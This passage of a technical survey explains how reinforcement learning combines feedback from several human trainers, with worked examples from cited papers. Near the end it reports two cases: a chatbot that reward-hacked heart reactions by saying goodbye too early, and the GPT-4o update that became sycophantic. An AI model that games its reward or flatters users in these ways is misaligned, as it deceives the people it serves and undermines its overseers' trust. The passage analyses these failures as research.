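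AC-Teach doesn't give each teacher an overall trust score, so it can choose a teacher's proposals in one part of the task and reject them in another. Kurenkov and colleagues report that their agent needed less experience than agents using other methods on three tasks: following a path, picking up and placing an object, and sweeping a cube with a hook.

Guo and colleagues object that AC-Teach relies on the environment's rewards and won't work well when these are very sparse, but Kurenkov and colleagues designed it for long tasks with sparse rewards. The critic can't rank proposals until some reward arrives, though partly competent teachers may lead the agent to a reward much sooner than random moves would.

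### Learning whether to trust, ignore or flip

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value for each expert without using the environment's rewards. Their experts choose the better of two behaviours instead of judging single actions. A neural network gives each behaviour a total reward R, and the probability that expert k prefers behaviour A to behaviour B is

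1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ [R(A) − R(B)]))

Here αₖ is the expert's trust value. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, an expert prefers A 88% of the time with a trust of 1, 50% with a trust of 0, and 12% with a trust of −1. The system adjusts the rewards and the trust values together to fit the experts' choices. An expert who usually agrees with the current rewards gains trust, while one who consistently disagrees ends up with negative trust, and the system then learns from the opposite of each of that expert's choices.

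The mirror-image problem also arises here, because reversing all the rewards and all the trust values leaves every probability unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust values and no differences in reward, so the first update is effectively a majority vote. Their method learned the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial one, but never with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones. Starting with large random rewards instead reduced the success rate with three reliable experts to 36%.

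They then tried every mixture of reliable, random and adversarial experts in a group of ten. The method learned the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. It reversed an expert's feedback only when that expert consistently gave reversed answers. An expert who did so a quarter or half of the time received a trust value near zero or slightly above it.

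Reversal also helped in simulated robot tasks with three reliable experts and one adversarial one. In a task of sweeping an object into a hole, the new method succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, succeeded roughly half as often, and PEBBLE, which treats all experts as equally reliable, stayed near zero. In a running task, the new method scored about 800, and the best alternative scored 570. The differences were smaller when the fourth expert answered at random, as one would expect if much of the gain came from reversal. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME was not designed for experts who consistently give the wrong answer.

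An adversarial expert can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable and three random experts produced a score of 263. Replacing one random expert with an adversarial one raised the score to 533. This kind of replacement helped in three of the four pairs of groups the researchers could compare, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

With that second group, they also tested a Dawid–Skene version of the model, which gives each expert a fixed probability of answering correctly. This version learned more slowly and levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for the new method. The comparison covers only one task and one mix of experts, but the MTIRL experiments lack a comparison of this kind.

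### Paying for another opinion

Asking again takes time or money, and some decisions justify spending more than others. In the MADDM paper, Guo and colleagues give the example of a $1,000 loan at 9% interest, which earns $90 if the borrower repays it and loses $1,000 if the borrower defaults. A lender might reasonably pay for several opinions on such a loan but only one on a much smaller risk.

MADDM chooses advisers one at a time. For each adviser, it draws a plausible accuracy τ from a beta distribution based on the adviser's record. Draws for newcomers vary widely, so the system sometimes tries them. It then calculates how far a "yes" or a "no" from this adviser would shift its current probabilities. With even prior odds, the adviser's expected contribution is

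(2τ − 1) × ½ × (shift after "yes" + shift after "no") × (gain if right + loss if wrong)

The system subtracts each adviser's price from that adviser's contribution and hires the adviser with the largest positive result. After hearing the answer, it recalculates the contributions of the remaining advisers, and it stops when none of them contributes more than their price.

Suppose a correct decision earns 100 and a wrong one loses 100. Adviser A has a drawn accuracy of 0.9 and charges 18, while B has 0.7 and charges 8. Under the Bayes part of the voting rule alone, A contributes 64 and B contributes 16, so the system hires A. If A says "yes", the probability of "yes" becomes 0.9. B's expected contribution is then 6.4, less than its price of 8, so the system stops. If the gain and loss were both 500, B's expected contribution would be 32, and the system would hire B as well.

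But B's answer cannot change the decision, because the probability of "yes" is still 0.79 even if B says "no". MADDM's formula assigns value to any shift in probability, even one that can't change the decision. B's answer might still be useful in combination with others or as evidence about the advisers, but the formula doesn't measure either benefit directly.

Guo and colleagues found significant differences in 527 of 600 comparisons between MADDM and three other methods. These differences do not all necessarily favor MADDM, which performed worse than randomly chosen advisers when average accuracy was low.

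To use this approach on the grid, the system would have to estimate how much each label matters. MTIRL's review uses only the confidence value, so it treats a doubtful label in an open corner just like one at the only gap between two cliffs. Guo and colleagues suggest that future work concentrate feedback on more critical states. Erskine and colleagues choose which actions to ask about by *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the two answers are equally likely. Entropy alone doesn't measure how much a label matters either.

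In *Ask-AC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the agent learns when to ask an adviser for an action. The system also encourages it to ask in states where its estimate of future reward differs sharply from what it later received. Liu and colleagues report that the agent performed about as well as one with constant supervision while asking for much less advice. Like REPaIR, this method relies on the environment's rewards.

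### When the minority is right

Filters that rate trainers by how much they agree with each other can remove correct feedback because too few trainers gave it. In the test with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones, Hosseini and colleagues' method reversed the reliable expert's answers. MTIRL can make a similar mistake at the start, when it reduces the trust it assigns to a good trainer who disagrees with a wrong majority.

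Even in a competent group, the minority is sometimes right. If five trainers are each right 70% of the time, the minority is right in 30% of 3-to-2 votes. Overruling it is still the best choice if all the trainers are equally accurate, but doing so is a more serious problem when one trainer knows something the others don't.

In the earlier example, trainers are right about 80% of ordinary moves but only 30% of the misleading ones, which make up a tenth of the total. If one of the five trainers has seen the hidden cliffs and is right about 90% of the misleading moves, that trainer's overall accuracy is 81%, and the others' is 75%. Log-odds weights based on these averages give the same result as a simple majority vote, which is right about the misleading moves only 32% of the time. Even with every trainer's average estimated correctly, the system usually overrules the one trainer who understands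 these moves.

Separate trust estimates for different parts of the board would help, but they require more feedback. Hosseini and colleagues leave this to future work. They also suggest using outside evidence to establish which direction is correct, and a few known answers could provide that evidence. REPaIR and AC-Teach don't count how many trainers agree, so a single trainer can prevail if the environment's rewards support that trainer's feedback.

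It also helps to keep the original votes. If a filter deletes a dissenting judgement, later evidence about the trainer can't restore it. MTIRL stores the votes, so they can regain influence when the trust estimates change, as in the example where the same five votes first produced "bad" and later "good". But if the majority keeps making the same mistake, the trust estimates will continue to favour the majority, and the correct votes won't change the verdict.

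## What pooled feedback can do when the environment rarely rewards

Trainers can help most when the environment rarely gives rewards, but their mistakes are also hardest to catch then. Rewards from the environment could expose a mistake that most trainers share, but the agent may go thousands of episodes without receiving any.

### Two claims that need different tests

The case for pooled feedback under sparse rewards combines two claims. The first is that feedback on every move can replace the missing reward, which takes only one good trainer. The second is that pooling several trainers makes the feedback a reliable replacement. Comparing an agent that gets feedback with one that doesn't tests only the first claim. Testing the second requires comparing a pool with a single trainer, or comparing two ways of combining the same votes.

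In MTIRL's grid test, pooled feedback did better than feedback from a single trainer. But the trainers' labels replaced the environment's reward altogether, so the agent received a reward for every move. The test therefore shows that an agent can learn from pooled labels, but not how those labels would combine with a rare reward at the goal. That reward might expose bad labels, or it might be too small to matter, as in the earlier loop example.

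### Why bad trainers are hard to expose

Suppose the agent on the 10-by-10 grid gets 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, including falling off a cliff. Before the first success, every episode has a total of 0, however good or bad the trainers were. REPaIR, the filter that checks feedback against episode totals, would have to divide zero by zero, because the highest and lowest totals are the same. Filters that use learned action values can't help while those values are all zero. A trainer who steers the agent away from the goal also prevents the success that would provide evidence against that trainer.

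The first success helps less than one might hope. Suppose the agent starts 18 steps from the goal and gets there in 100 moves without bumping into an edge. Then 59 of its moves took it closer and 41 took it further away. All 100 belong to an episode with a total of 1, so REPaIR would trust a "good" for any of them and reverse a correct "bad" for the 41 steps in the wrong direction. Later episodes wouldn't fix this, because REPaIR keeps the best total for each move, and a shorter route also earns 1. (A small cost for each step, which REPaIR's own test included, would favour shorter routes.)

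Early in training, the trainers' agreement with each other is therefore the main evidence of their accuracy.

### Asking about the most uncertain moves

Erskine and colleagues keep the environment's reward, however rare, and add feedback on the moves whose quality is most uncertain. After each episode, their system calculates the probability that each move the agent made was the best one in its state. It combines the trainers' votes with the agent's experience:

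P(best | votes, experience) ∝ P(best | votes) × P(best | experience) / P(best)

P(best) is the probability before any evidence, which is one quarter if there are four actions. Dividing by it avoids counting it twice.

For the part based on experience, the system treats each action's value as a bell curve centred on the current estimate. The curve's standard deviation is σ/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and σ is a constant that the researchers choose. The probability that an action is best is the chance that a random draw from its curve is higher than the draws from all the other curves. If two actions have estimated values of 0.6 and 0.4, and σ is 1, the first has a 61% probability of being best after four tries of each. If the estimates are the same after 100 tries of each, the probability is 92%.

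The system measures uncertainty by entropy, which normally peaks at even odds. But with four actions, complete ignorance means a probability of 0.25, not 0.5. Erskine and colleagues therefore rescale the probability p before calculating the entropy H, where n is the number of actions:

p′ = p / [p + (1 − p)/(n − 1)]

H = −p′ log₂ p′ − (1 − p′) log₂ (1 − p′)

| Probability that the move is best (four actions) | Ordinary entropy | Rescaled entropy |
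|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The system requests feedback from the trainers on the moves with the highest rescaled entropy. It considers only moves the agent has made, so it doesn't request feedback about places the agent never visits.

Before the first reward, however, this measure does little to rank cells. If the agent has tried all four moves in a cell equally often and no trainer has judged them, each move has a probability of 0.25 and the cell has an entropy of 1, so all such cells are tied. The system can avoid asking again about moves that trainers have already judged, but it can't distinguish a dangerous gap from an open corner.

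### What better questions add

The researchers tested this with four simulated trainers, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. They compared three agents: one that used ordinary Q-learning without feedback, one that asked about randomly chosen moves, and one that asked about the most uncertain moves. Each trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated this 50 times.

In *Frozen Lake*, one of the games, the agent must cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole. The researchers used an open map with several routes and three maps where every route goes through narrow gates. The scores below are areas under the learning curve, which are larger when an agent learns sooner or performs better. The units are unclear, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

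| Task | No feedback | Random questions | Most uncertain moves | Gain over random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, open | 0.00 | 32.88 | 34.76 | 6% |
| Frozen Lake, easy gates | 0.24 | 38.30 | 38.59 | 1% |
| Frozen Lake, medium gates | −0.01 | 31.38 | 35.14 | 12% |
| Frozen Lake, hard gates | 0.00 | 19.12 | 26.40 | 38% |
| Pac-Man | 546.91 | 632.02 | 660.77 | 5% |
| Taxi | 201.33 | 209.19 | 209.75 | 0.3% |

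On Frozen Lake, having any feedback mattered far more than choosing the questions well. The agent without trainers made almost no progress, which supports the claim that feedback can replace a missing reward. Choosing the questions helped most on the two hardest maps.

Erskine and colleagues suggest that uncertainty on open maps is often harmless because several actions are equally good. Suppose that in an open corner, going up and going right are equally good and the other two moves are clearly bad. More experience won't give the agent a reason to favour either good move, so each keeps a probability of about 0.5, and the entropy stays at 0.81. A move through a dangerous gap that is 90% likely to be right has an entropy of only 0.22. The system would therefore ask for feedback on the corner first, although a mistake at the gap would do much more harm.

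The same explanation could apply to *Taxi*, where the agent drives a passenger from a pickup point to a destination, and both locations change from episode to episode. The researchers also suspect that high entropy early in training may simply reflect how little the agent knows.

The near-zero scores without feedback may exaggerate how hard Frozen Lake is. The experiments used an exploration rule that makes an action worth 1 only about 1.9 times as likely as an action worth 0. The paper doesn't give the size of the goal reward, but if it was 1, as in the standard game, the agent without feedback would have kept moving almost at random even after learning the route. The trainers' votes can overcome this, because one vote from a trainer with an estimated accuracy of 0.9 multiplies an action's odds by about nine.

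The experiment provides little evidence about whether pooling made the feedback reliable, because it had no comparison with a single trainer or a majority vote. The system also started with the same estimated accuracy for all four trainers, so its first verdicts were effectively majority votes. With these trainers, a majority vote is right 74% of the time if a coin toss settles ties, while weighting each vote by the log-odds of the trainer's true accuracy would give the right answer 91% of the time. The results don't show how much of that improvement the system achieved.

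A final test involved controlling blood sugar in type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of preclinical trials for some insulin treatments. The agent chose among six insulin doses. Five simulated trainers, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, each gave feedback about 10% of the time.

For a virtual adult, the agent kept blood sugar in the target range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% when it asked trainers random questions, and 89% when it asked about moves it was unsure of. The figures were 46%, 70% and 76% for an adolescent, and 37%, 50% and 54% for a child. Most of the gain again came from having any feedback rather than from choosing the questions. But the agent was already in range much of the time without feedback, so it could find some reward on its own.

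### Advice before the first move

People can also tell the agent what they know before it starts learning. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, had advisers rate cells on a Frozen Lake map from −2 for a hole to +2 for the goal. Like MTIRL, the method uses subjective logic, but its opinions are about the map rather than the trainers. Each rating has an uncertainty between 0 and 1, and more certain ratings change the agent's starting policy more.

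Suppose the agent initially takes each of the four moves with probability 0.25, and an adviser rates a neighbouring cell −2. The probability of stepping into that cell falls to 0.16 if the adviser's uncertainty is 0.5, to about 0.08 if it is 0.2, and to zero if there is no uncertainty. A wrong but fully certain adviser could therefore block the only route to the goal.

The test used one map of 12 by 12 cells, about a fifth of them holes, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. An agent moving at random reached the goal about once in 100,000 episodes. Over 10,000 episodes, an agent that learned without advice reached it 607 times, and an agent advised by one person who rated a tenth of the cells with no uncertainty reached it 8,908 times.

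A few accurate hints can make a very difficult search easy. The evidence for using two advisers is much weaker. Dagenais and David report that an agent advised by two people who each rated 5% of the cells succeeded 5,544 times, compared with 4,727 times for an agent advised by one person who rated 10%. But that comparison set the single adviser's uncertainty at 0.4. At 0.2, the single adviser's agent succeeded 8,608 times. The researchers seem to have compared the pair with a single adviser at the uncertainty level that gave the most similar score, so the pair's small advantage doesn't mean much.

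The two advisers' uncertainty depended on their distance from the cell they were rating, and which parts of the map they knew best affected how often the agent succeeded. In the successful pair, one adviser stood at the start and the other at the goal. When they stood in the other two corners, the agent succeeded only 2,868 times.

The advisers appear to have been the researchers themselves, and no test included deliberately wrong ratings. The experiment therefore shows how two people can fill gaps in each other's knowledge, which is a different benefit from correcting each other's mistakes.

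### Letting people decide only where the agent explores

In most of the systems described so far, a wrong judgement directly affects which actions the agent learns to prefer. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with *HuGE* (Human Guided Exploration), which uses people's judgements to choose where the agent explores, while the agent learns how to move from its own experience.

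In HuGE, a person sees two situations the agent has already reached and says which is closer to the goal. A neural network learns from these comparisons to estimate each situation's distance d from the goal, much as Hosseini and colleagues' network learned rewards.

The agent then picks a situation it has already visited, called a *breadcrumb*, with probability proportional to exp(−αd). A larger α makes the agent rely more on people's answers, and α = 0 makes every visited situation equally likely to be picked. The agent uses its current policy to reach the breadcrumb and then moves at random, which may take it somewhere new.

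The agent learns from these trips through *hindsight relabelling*. Suppose it sets out for the goal on the grid but ends up beside a cliff. The trip failed, but its record is still a valid example of how to reach that cell. The policy takes a destination as an input and learns to imitate such examples, so the agent learns how to reach some place from every trip, without any reward or human judgement. Once the agent reaches the goal while exploring, it also has examples of how to get there.

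### Why wrong answers do less harm

Suppose the agent has visited three cells with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4, and α is 1. It picks them as breadcrumbs with probabilities of 71%, 26% and 3.5%. If mistaken answers have swapped the estimates for the nearest and furthest cells, the agent usually explores from the wrong place, but it still starts from the best cell about once in 28 trips.

In the earlier loop example, a single wrong "good" made walking back and forth worth more than reaching the goal. A wrong comparison in HuGE could make the agent visit the same two cells too often, but the agent wouldn't learn from it that staying there is the aim. The trips would still be valid examples of how to reach those cells.

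This protection has limits. Torne and colleagues say that the agent still converges to the best policy if the feedback is wrong or missing, only more slowly. The delay may be short on a small grid, but in a task with many possible situations, undirected exploration could take longer than anyone is willing to wait. The method also needs a goal that people can recognise from a picture, and it doesn't learn their preferences about how the agent reaches it.

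HuGE also doesn't estimate anyone's accuracy, though it tolerates bad answers. All comparisons train the same network, so a person who always picks the wrong button has as much influence per answer as a careful one.

### Tests with a crowd, with noise and on robots

For their largest test with people, Torne and colleagues recruited 109 volunteers in 13 countries through acquaintances. The task was to make a simulated robot arm open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, in that order. The researchers suggested that each volunteer make 30 comparisons, which took about two minutes, and collected 2,678 in total.

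The agent learned the task, which shows that brief contributions by people who aren't experts can teach an agent a long task. It did better than with comparisons generated by a program, and better than in a run with four people. But those four people had given only 1,670 comparisons. The crowd gave 60% more, which could explain its advantage, so the test doesn't show that many people are better than a few.

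The researchers also compared HuGE with a method that turns comparisons into a reward, using program-generated feedback for both. In a block-stacking task, HuGE finished an average distance of 0.0 from the goal, and the other method finished 6.5 away. But the other method used a different learning algorithm, which still finished 6.6 away with a detailed reward written by the researchers. The other method's failure on this task therefore can't be attributed to errors in the feedback.

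The researchers tested noisy feedback in a simulated building with four rooms. A program answered the comparisons using distances to which the researchers had added random errors. The centres of neighbouring rooms were about 0.5 apart. If the errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 1, the program would compare two such centres correctly only about 64% of the time. The agent still learned to reach the goal at this noise level, although noisier answers slowed learning.

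*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) found that replacing some ratings with random ones also slowed learning for an agent trained on ratings of whole episodes. Mistakes that trainers share are a greater worry than random errors. If a picture makes a spot behind a wall look close to the goal, more answers will only make the network more confident in the wrong direction.

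In the four-room task, HuGE worked about as well with five comparisons per round as with 20 or 100, but much worse with one. The network also generalised to situations that people hadn't compared, so HuGE needed 40% to 59% fewer answers than a version in which the agent went only to situations people had picked directly. The agent could still reach the goal when the researchers stopped updating the network partway through training, although it took longer.

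The researchers then trained a real robot arm, starting with five imperfect demonstrations of each task. It learned to pick up and place objects from about 130 comparisons and to draw the letter U from about 150. The drawing task took about six hours, while the paper gives both 20 and 30 hours for the pick-and-place task. These tests show that the method can work outside a simulation, but they don't test pooled feedback because all the comparisons in each task came from one person.

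### Later systems

HuGE returns the agent to a starting position after every attempt, which is easy in a simulation but laborious with a robot. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement with a successor called GEAR. The robot alternates between trying to reach the goal and trying to return to the start, so it practises continuously.

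Without resets, a breadcrumb that looks close to the goal may be out of reach from the robot's current position. GEAR therefore also estimates how often the robot's past trips have connected its current situation with each possible breadcrumb. It discards those with too little evidence of a connection and chooses among the rest using people's comparisons. If none remain, the robot explores at random. This check uses only the robot's own experience, so the crowd's feedback can't make the robot head for a breadcrumb that the check has ruled out.

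Balsells and colleagues collected comparisons from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and tested the system in simulation and on real robots. People can answer through a website whenever they are available, while the robot keeps practising. This suits a pool of occasional trainers better than MTIRL, where the agent needs feedback before it can learn from a new action.

More recently, in *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) let a person say how to improve an action, for example "more to the left". They report that this helped agents explore more efficiently in two sparse-reward tasks, and they also used it to train a real robot to navigate. Such a correction conveys more than "bad", but combining corrections from several people would need a rule other than counting votes. If one person steers the robot left around an obstacle and another steers it right, averaging their advice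 could send it straight into the obstacle.

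## When trainers disagree about what is good

Two trainers who steer a robot round opposite sides of an obstacle may both be right. The accuracy estimates described so far don't allow for this, because they all rely on every question having one right answer. That assumption is reasonable when judging a step towards a cliff, but not when judging matters of taste or priorities.

### Sixty against forty

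Suppose 100 trainers judge a chatbot's answers. Sixty want short answers and 40 want long ones. Each trainer applies their own preference without error, saying "good" to every answer of the length they want and "bad" to the rest.

Two trainers always agree if they have the same aim and always disagree otherwise, so the product of their reliabilities in the earlier agreement formula is +1 within each group and −1 across the groups. The 60 therefore get a reliability of +1 and the 40 get −1. Swapping the signs would give the same products, but the usual assumption that trainers are better than chance on average rules that out. The estimated accuracies are then 100% and 0%, which fit the votes perfectly, so the data give no reason to doubt them.

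The log-odds rule then reverses the votes of the 40, so a short answer with 60 "good" votes and 40 "bad" ones counts as if all 100 trainers had approved it. This would be the right correction if the 40 had confused the two buttons, which would produce exactly the same votes as disagreement about what is good.

Real trainers usually share some aims. If everyone agrees on the 70% of answers that are plainly right or wrong, and length matters only for the rest, the 40 trainers get an estimated accuracy of 0.7 and now look careless instead of adversarial. But two careless trainers with an accuracy of 0.7 and independent errors would agree on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of answers, whereas the 40 agree with each other on all of them. Comparing predicted with actual agreement would therefore show that the system's model was wrong.

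Erskine and colleagues mention that people in a crowd have mixed skills and motives, but their model describes each trainer only by an accuracy and assumes that each state has exactly one best action. In their blood-sugar task, a doctor who worries most about dangerously low blood sugar might favour a smaller insulin dose than other doctors. If most of the others disagreed, the system would lower its estimate of that doctor's accuracy.

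*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses whether designers should preserve such disagreement or average it out. It describes three models of what *annotators*, the people who supply the judgements, contribute: extension, evidence and authority. The choice of model affects how to treat the 40. If annotators' judgements are evidence about a fact, it makes sense to give accurate people more weight. If annotators have the authority to decide how the system should behave, there is no separate fact about answer length for the 40 to get wrong.

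### Telling a difference from a mistake

Asking trainers the same question again can help distinguish those who have a different aim from those who were careless, because a trainer with a different aim is likely to repeat their answer. But a trainer who misunderstood the question is also likely to repeat their answer, so this method can't distinguish a different aim from a misunderstanding.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some answers reflect no preference at all. They cite a 1964 study in which people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. They recommend repeating questions in later sessions, rewording them without changing their meaning, and varying the order of the options. An answer that stays the same throughout is more likely to reflect a real preference.

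When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency shifts the results in one direction instead of cancelling out. But the people they removed may also have held different views from the rest, so these changes don't by themselves show that the new verdicts are better.

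Consistency checks also miss disagreements that arise because people interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. All three can be perfectly consistent, so the remedy is to ask a clearer question.

Asking for reasons can expose this problem. A trainer who objects that an answer is too long has a preference, while one who says that a cliff looked like floor has made a mistake. Researchers could also ask the 40 to judge on behalf of someone who wants short answers. If they agree with the 60, they can judge length, and their original votes reflected their own preferences.

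### Reliability scores in language-model training

Developers of language models are adopting accuracy estimates too. Hosseini and colleagues list several recent methods, including RE-PO, which uses a procedure like EM to estimate how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RGPO. Annotators compare two responses and choose one or declare a tie, and RGPO applies the Dawid–Skene model to these three labels. It assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference, though Huang and colleagues say they don't mean to force a single objectively correct answer.

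RGPO also gives contested comparisons less influence on training. It adds up the annotators' reliabilities on each side, ignoring ties, and converts the totals to shares. If H is the entropy of those shares, the weight of the comparison is

w = ½ [tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1]

where λ is a positive setting and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, H is 0.97. With λ = 0.5, the comparison gets a weight of 0.53, while a unanimous one gets 0.98. The weight can't fall below one half, whatever the value of λ, so even an evenly split comparison counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

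The method would be even less cautious with the 60 and the 40, treating their split as almost unanimous. Since the 40 always choose the opposite of the estimated true preference, their reliability would be close to zero, and nearly all the remaining weight would be on the side of the 60. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO outperforms widely used training methods, but an average gain doesn't show that the annotators who lost influence were mistaken.

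### When nobody judges the same answer twice

Chatbot users judge answers in their own conversations, so most answers receive one judgement or none. Methods that compare several people's votes on the same answer therefore can't be used. A *reward model*, a learned function that predicts people's judgements, can still combine the feedback by using what similar answers have in common.

For binary feedback, the model gives each answer a score r and converts it into a probability of "good", p = 1/(1 + exp(−r)). Training adjusts the model to reduce the *classification loss*, also known as binary cross-entropy:

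loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the person said "good" and 0 if the person said "bad". If the model predicts "good" with probability 0.9, the loss is 0.11 after a "good" and 2.30 after a "bad", so confident mistakes give the largest losses.

If people approve a share q of similar answers, the average loss is smallest when p = q, so the model learns the share of people who approve. In the example, it learns 0.6 for short answers and 0.4 for long ones. A chatbot trained to maximise this score will always give short answers, so the 40% of people who prefer long ones will never get them.

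The model would learn the same values if all 100 trainers wanted short answers but misjudged 40% of what they saw. With one anonymous verdict per answer, no amount of data can separate disagreement from error. Recording who gave each verdict would help, because it would show whether the same people kept approving long answers. Hosseini and colleagues' trust values use such records without requiring two people to judge the same comparison. But the 40 trainers who want long answers would get negative trust because they are the minority.

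The average also depends on how much feedback each person gives. If each of the 40 gives twice as many verdicts as each of the 60, long answers receive 57% approval and the chatbot switches to them. The average doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so someone who finds an answer slightly too short counts the same as someone who finds it unusable.

### Hearts as rewards

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested this approach on a large scale in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart emoji that people can add to Meta AI chatbot responses. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Only about 0.1% of responses receive a heart. The researchers labelled these 1 and all others 0, so a missing heart counted as a "no".

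They trained the reward model on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. If they sampled at random within each class, this multiplied every response's odds of a heart by about 111, which raises the predicted probabilities but doesn't change the ranking. In later conversations, the model scored a response with a heart above one without in about 85% of random pairs. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts.

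Han and colleagues also tested whether verdicts on single responses could replace comparisons. They took an existing set of compared responses, kept one response at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 samples. This is encouraging for binary feedback in general, but the labels came from annotators who had seen both responses, and about half were positive. Hearts are much rarer, and a response may lack one for many reasons.

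In a live test, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot. All three were trained for helpfulness and safety, with different weights on predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. The significance test treated every prompt as independent, although one user could send many, so the evidence for the smaller increase (p = 0.034) is weaker than it looks. The larger increase is much less likely to be due to chance.

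The last column shows *reward hacking*, in which a system earns more reward without doing what its designers wanted. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data. The version with the highest weight on hearts started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished, sometimes in every response. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

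Users may have sincerely meant every heart that led to this habit. The reward model learned to predict which responses receive hearts, and more data of the same kind would have strengthened its prediction that goodbyes receive them. The rate of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, so people who use the chatbot in these ways probably had the most influence on its tone for everyone.

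### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a problem with user feedback in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable responses.

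Adding more users, like adding trainers whose errors are correlated, reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that many of them share. Suppose people approve 70% of frank answers and 75% of flattering ones. With 100 ratings of each kind, the typical chance error in the difference is about six percentage points, so the preference for flattery is hard to detect. With a million ratings of each, the chance error falls to about 0.06 points and the preference is unmistakable.

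OpenAI was unlikely to catch this in its trials with a small number of users, because those trials relied partly on the same thumbs ratings. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong.

The ratings may not have caused the problem alone. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and says that several changes, including those to memory and data freshness, may have contributed in combination.

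In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up for flattery isn't simply user error, because a person may sincerely enjoy being flattered and later regret the decision it encouraged. The thumbs-up records what the person wanted at the time, so learning about the regret would require asking again later.

### Finding the minority

If people really do have different aims, a system can look for groups among them. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, do this with comparisons between two stretches of an agent's behaviour. They record each vote as +1 or −1 and calculate how closely each pair of users' votes vary together. They then find the *leading eigenvector* of the resulting table, a list with one number vᵢ per user, such that multiplying two users' numbers roughly reproduces how similarly they vote. The combined verdict on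 a comparison is the sign of

v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₘfₘ

where fᵢ is user i's vote and m is the number of users.

In simulated crowds of 7 to 15 people, this rule was more accurate than a majority vote about 90% of the time, usually by up to four percentage points. The advantage was larger when some people were much more accurate than others.

Suppose 60 trainers want short answers and 40 want long ones. The method would give each of the 60 a weight of 0.1 and each of the 40 a weight of −0.1. The signs separate the groups perfectly, but using these weights in the formula would reverse the minority's votes, so it matters whether someone looks at the groups before combining their votes.

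Chhan and colleagues tested the detection method on a simulated hopping robot. Eleven of 15 simulated users wanted it to move forward quickly, and the other four wanted it to jump high. When the users compared the behaviour of a robot that had trained for 25,000 steps, their weights fell into two groups. In a crowd of 150, with 40 in the minority, the system found both groups without being given the number of groups. It then combined each group's votes separately, with an error rate of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority.

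After 100,000 steps of training, the groups could no longer be told apart. The robot had learned to do both things well, so behaviour that was better by one standard was usually better by the other, and the users stopped disagreeing. This was good for the users, but the robot had learned from the average of the two true rewards, not from the users' votes. The result shows that a system can find a minority only if it asks people about behaviour on which their aims conflict.

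The method requires every user to judge every comparison, which chatbot users don't do. Chhan and colleagues also leave open how to use the groups once the system has found them.

### What averaging does to comparisons

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what happens when nobody separates the groups. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't available to the reward model, such as who is answering. They prove that the standard way of learning from pooled comparisons ranks options by *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the others.

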